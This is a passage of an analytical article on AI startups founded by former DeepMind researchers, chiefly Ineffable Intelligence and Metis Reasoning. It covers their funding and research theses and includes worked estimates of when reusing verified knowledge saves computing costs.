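Silver was one of DeepMind's first employees and ran its reinforcement-learning group. Kahn reported in January 2026, in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, that he had left to pursue superintelligence, or AI smarter than any human. Geordie Rose, a Canadian entrepreneur and friend of Silver's, had already set up Ineffable Intelligence in November 2025 and later moved into an advisory role, according to Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (2026).

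A seed round is normally a young company's first substantial funding, often a few million dollars. Ineffable raised $1.1 billion in its seed round at a valuation of $5.1 billion, according to City AM's *Former Deepmind star lands $1.1bn backing for AI startup*. The venture capital firms Sequoia and Lightspeed led the round. The British Business Bank, a development bank owned by the UK government, lists Nvidia, Google, Index, EQT, Evantic, Flying Fish, DST Global and BOND among the other investors, and calls the round the largest of its kind in European history. In February, *Ex-DeepMind scientist seeks $1bn for ‘superhuman intelligence’ startup* (Dharampal-Hornby, 2026) had reported a valuation of about $4 billion, so the $5.1 billion probably includes the new money. If so, the investors bought about 22% of the company.

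The British Business Bank contributed $20 million, just under 2% of the round. Sovereign AI, a government fund for British AI companies, also invested but keeps the amount confidential. It typically invests £1 million to £10 million, according to the UK government's *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge*, so the two public investors probably supplied no more than about 3% between them. Sovereign AI also offers Ineffable access to the country's largest AI supercomputers and help with visas (Sovereign AI, 2026).

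On 16 June, Google Cloud (2026) announced that it would provide the new lab's infrastructure. Ineffable will use one of the largest clusters of Google's A5X machines, which contain Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, according to The Next Web's *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*. Google and Nvidia therefore supply Ineffable as well as invest in it. Some of their money may come back to them as sales, so their investment is weaker evidence that they believe in Silver's ideas than the same sum from a firm with nothing to sell him.

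In September, Ineffable confirmed six recruits with the title of cofounder. Chris Apps, Wojciech Czarnecki and Junhyuk Oh had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II. Lasse Espeholt had built weather models at Google, Alexandre Laterre had run research at the AI company InstaDeep, and Heather Gorham had been a partner at Flying Fish, Ineffable's first investor. *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it* (Constantin, 2026) argues that Silver is rebuilding a DeepMind team from before the lab reorganised around its Gemini language models. Oh has used AI to discover new reinforcement-learning algorithms, and Kahn expects Ineffable to automate some of its own research in the same way.

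### Two lessons from AlphaGo

Silver objects to language models because they learn from people. He told City AM that human data is "like a kind of fossil fuel" that provides a useful shortcut, while systems that learn for themselves are like a renewable fuel. Ineffable wants to build what it calls a superlearner, an agent that starts without human text and learns by acting in simulated worlds and observing the results.

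Move 37 can illustrate both this idea and Graepel's. Kahn points out that the experts who thought the move was a mistake might have taught AlphaGo never to play it if they had rated its moves during training, as people rate language models' answers. This is a fair criticism of human ratings, but DeepSeek and other developers also reward language models for answers that software can check, and an expert's prejudice doesn't affect that reward.

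Silver's best evidence is AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games and became far stronger than the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. The AlphaGo Zero paper gives it an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with 4,858 for AlphaGo Master, a version with the same network design and learning method that started from human games and used some hand-made features. Removing the human contribution therefore explains perhaps 330 points of AlphaGo Zero's gain. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Sequoia's explanation of its investment, Huang and Lin credit the removal of human data with the whole rise from about 3,700 to over 5,000, but most of it came from other improvements.

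Search added more than 2,000 points to AlphaGo Zero's rating, so the program supports Graepel's lesson at least as well as Silver's. It also shows that a developer can follow both lessons.

Two of Silver's later projects started from human data. AlphaStar first learned to imitate recorded games between people, and AlphaProof first trained on human code and mathematics. These projects make it harder to present his career as a steady move away from human knowledge, though they don't prove that a superlearner needs to start with human data.

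A superlearner also needs an environment to learn in. Huang and Lin imagine a machine that derives the laws of physics from first principles, but a simulator contains only the physics its programmers put there. An agent can discover unnoticed consequences of those rules, as AlphaGo did in Go. To learn anything the simulator leaves out, it would need real experiments, with the same delays and errors that Metis faces.

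The founders would also disagree about what counts as success. Huang and Lin welcome the prospect of "non-human strategies for reasoning". Graepel sees a strategy that people can't follow as the problem to solve, and a system that never learned from people may be unlikely to use concepts they recognise. Metis's difficulty is instead coming up with conclusions in the first place. Its record might make them easy to check, but it plans to rely partly on language models to propose them.

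### Other labs, other theses

Journalists and investors call companies of this kind "neolabs". Some reject language models as the main route to better AI, while others want to use these models differently.

Yann LeCun, who praised Graepel's essay, founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) after leaving Meta, where he was chief scientist. AMI is developing neural networks, called world models, that predict how a situation will change. Such a network might predict what happens to a cup if a robot pushes it, so the robot can compare several actions before choosing one. LeCun and Graepel both want a system to search before it acts. But a learned world model keeps its knowledge in its weights, so it doesn't meet Graepel's demand for facts that people can read and edit.

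AMI announced in March 2026 that it had raised $1.03 billion. In September, *Former DeepMind world-model researchers' startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M* (Dina, 2026) reported that Index and Lightspeed were set to lead a round for Emulate, another world-model company. Both firms had already invested in Ineffable, so they seem to be backing several theories.

Discovery Loop is closer to Metis in its aims. Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, founded it with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le to "automate the experimental loop" in science and engineering, according to pharmaphorum's *Google defectors set up AI-based scientific method company*. They are starting with machine-learning research and will be their own first customer. This is a sensible place to start because a computer can run and score many such experiments without waiting for cells to grow. The founders want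 to tackle medicine later, but success in machine-learning research would not show that the method works there.

Inherent, a London lab founded by DeepMind alumni, says its Faraday agent beats OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at reproducing the findings of research papers. Four Signals reported this in *London-based Inherent, founded by DeepMind alumni and with $50M in seed funding* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch story. The company also says Faraday is much smaller than the models it beat. If true, this would support the idea that a specialised system can save computing power. But GPT-5.5 is older than GPT-6 Astra, and reproducing a known finding is easier to score than making a new one.

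The dates in the last column of this table are those of the latest reports on what each lab has produced.

| Lab | Founders | Thesis | Money raised | Shipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metis Reasoning | Thore Graepel, Piers Ingram, Michael Warren, David Berman | Explicit knowledge, a separate judge and search | No sum announced | Nothing public; private prototype (October 2026) |
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver | Learning from experience without human data | $1.1 billion | No product (September 2026) |
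| Advanced Machine Intelligence | Yann LeCun, Saining Xie and others | World models | $1.03 billion | No product reported (May 2026) |
| Discovery Loop | Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals, Quoc Le | Automated experiments | Not disclosed | No product reported (summer 2026) |
| Inherent | DeepMind alumni | Agents that reproduce research | $50 million | Faraday agent announced (August 2026) |

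Several of these founders came from DeepMind, and a count from May 2026 suggests that many more may follow. Tech.eu's *DeepMind alumni start dozens of European startups in last 18 months* cites Evertrace, a data firm for investors, which identified 112 alumni. Of these, 38 had started a new company and 74 had moved into "stealth" roles. People often use that term while preparing a startup, but Tech.eu had not confirmed that each role meant a new company.

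The headline is misleading about location too, because 70 of the 112 entries were in the United States and 28 in the United Kingdom. Evertrace also defines alumni broadly, and its examples include former interns and a consultant, so the count doesn't measure how many senior researchers DeepMind has lost. The count also predates Metis, since Graepel left in the summer.

### Would Metis need less computing?

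Silver's plan needs a lot of computing because a superlearner has to generate its own experience. Its computers must repeatedly run the agent, simulate the results of its actions and update the network. In its first three days of training, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself and ran 1,600 simulations for each move. At 150 moves a game, that is more than a trillion simulations to learn one board game.

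Metis promises to use less computing by reusing verified knowledge. The saving would come when models answer users' questions. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) argues that answering these questions now takes more energy than training the models, and that reasoning models have raised the computing needed for each query by orders of magnitude.

Whether reuse saves money depends on how often the same question comes up. Suppose it costs $50 to establish and verify a claim, $0.10 to look it up later, and $1 to have a language model produce a fresh answer. Each lookup then saves $0.90, so the number of uses needed to recover the cost of verification is:

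break-even uses = verification cost ÷ (cost of a fresh answer − cost of a lookup) = 50 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 55.6

Reuse therefore becomes cheaper from the 56th use, when the stored claim has cost $55.60 in total, against $56 for fresh answers. These prices are illustrative, since Metis has published none, but changing them shows what the saving depends on.

| Assumption | Verification | Fresh answer | Lookup | Uses needed |
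|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | $50 | $1.00 | $0.10 | 56 |
| Claim needs verifying twice | $100 | $1.00 | $0.10 | 112 |
| Answers and lookups become ten times cheaper | $50 | $0.10 | $0.01 | 556 |
| Verification becomes ten times cheaper too | $5 | $0.10 | $0.01 | 56 |
| Errors add an average of $5 to each fresh answer | $50 | $6.00 | $0.10 | 9 |

The last row assumes that the stored claim is always right, while a fresh answer has a 5% chance of an error that costs $100. On those figures, Metis's best financial argument is that it could prevent expensive mistakes. It would save much less on computing.

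Questions that recur 56 times tend to be about settled matters. Pharmacists repeatedly check whether two common drugs interact, engineers look up the strength of a standard steel, and customer-service staff explain the same refund rule. An unusual patient's diagnosis or a new research problem may never come up again in the same form, but parts of it may. A one-off bridge design can use hundreds of stored facts about materials and loads, much as a new proof in Lean uses old theorems from Mathlib.

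The "PhD-level scientific problems" that Graepel says his prototype can handle are probably among the questions least likely to be repeated. To save computing on them, the system would have to reuse smaller findings and recognise when an old finding applies to a new case. That recognition also takes computing, and applying a verified finding to the wrong case would produce a wrong answer.

Metis's claim also covers only computing costs, and verification often involves others. Customers will care about the total bill, which may rise even when the computing bill falls if, for example, a laboratory spends $50 on an experiment to verify a result.

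Language-model systems can store and reuse results as well. Vijayanathan and Sanchez-Silva (2026), in *Ontology‐Driven Observability*, describe one at Netflix, whose systems produce 38 million events a second. Agents running Claude trace the cause of a fault by querying databases that record how the company's services are connected. The agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem also looked up earlier results in a shared graph. So if reuse saves money, Metis's competitors can get much of the saving without adopting its whole design. Metis would need to show that its judge makes the stored claims more reliable, or that its system finds the right ones more cheaply.

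Independent work gives some support to the wider idea that explicit methods can work with little money and computing power. d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, argues for reusing symbolic knowledge instead of relying on ever more computing power. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe their program AlexNot, which has no neural network and searches for a short set of rules that explains the examples in a puzzle. It solved 13.33% of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test, at a cost of $0.000035 each.

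That is very cheap, but AlexNot failed on most of the puzzles, and Case and Danger don't recommend abandoning neural networks. They scored higher, 31.53% on a contest's leaderboard, by combining AlexNot with a neural system. Metis also plans a combined system, so it would still have to pay to run neural networks.

Generating new answers is getting cheaper. AI News' *NVIDIA and Google infrastructure cuts AI inference costs* (2026) reports that the two companies designed the A5X machines, which Ineffable will use, to cut the cost per token by up to ten times compared with the previous generation. This is the vendors' target, and "up to" allows for much smaller savings. A full tenfold cut would raise the break-even point in the example from 56 uses to 556, unless verification also became cheaper. The same chips can help Metis when a program checks its claims, but not when it has to wait for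 a clinical trial.

Better algorithms can have a similar effect. The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol ran on 48 of Google's specialised AI chips, while the much stronger AlphaGo Zero needed only four. A comparable advance in language models would make fresh answers cheaper and push the break-even point further away.

This gives small labs some hope, because a better method can help more than a larger computer. But large labs can adopt better methods too, and a lab with little computing power can test fewer ideas.

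### Paying before there is evidence

Investors in labs like these are mostly betting on people. Huang told City AM that fewer than a handful of researchers had done foundational work and that Silver was one of them. She and Lin argue that the largest advances in AI have come from people willing to ignore the consensus. Silver has an exceptional record, and investors who wait for a working superlearner will pay far more for a stake.

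A small chance of a very large return makes such a bet less reckless than it looks. Suppose Ineffable has a 5% chance of becoming worth $102 billion and will otherwise be worth nothing. Its expected value is then 5% of $102 billion, or $5.1 billion, which matches the company's valuation. Investors have already valued OpenAI and Anthropic well above $102 billion. If later funding rounds halve the early investors' share, those investors need a 10% chance of the same outcome to break even on average, and a higher chance to be compensated for the wait.

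Nobody has a good way to tell a 5% chance from a 1% chance, and at 1% the company would be worth about a fifth of what the investors paid. Silver's record in games is only a rough guide, because those games had clear rules or scores and allowed unlimited practice. Successful people have often ignored the consensus, but so have many whose ideas failed, and investors hear less about them. The British Business Bank's announcement includes both a director's hope for a "paradigm shift" and a statement that the investment is not an endorsement of Ineffable or its products.

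According to FutureSearch, a company that publishes forecasts, Ineffable's training cluster started running in June 2026, but the lab released no paper, demonstration or benchmark that summer. FutureSearch also found no public timetable. Silver has pledged all his personal gains from the company's shares to charity, which removes one motive for exaggerating but isn't evidence that the method works.

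Metis has published no benchmark either, so the same objection applies to anyone who funds it now. Its investors could at least make part of their money conditional on a test. Graepel expects to have a version ready for external testing by mid-April 2027. Investors could ask independent experts to compare it with a current language model that has the same documents, tools and computing budget.
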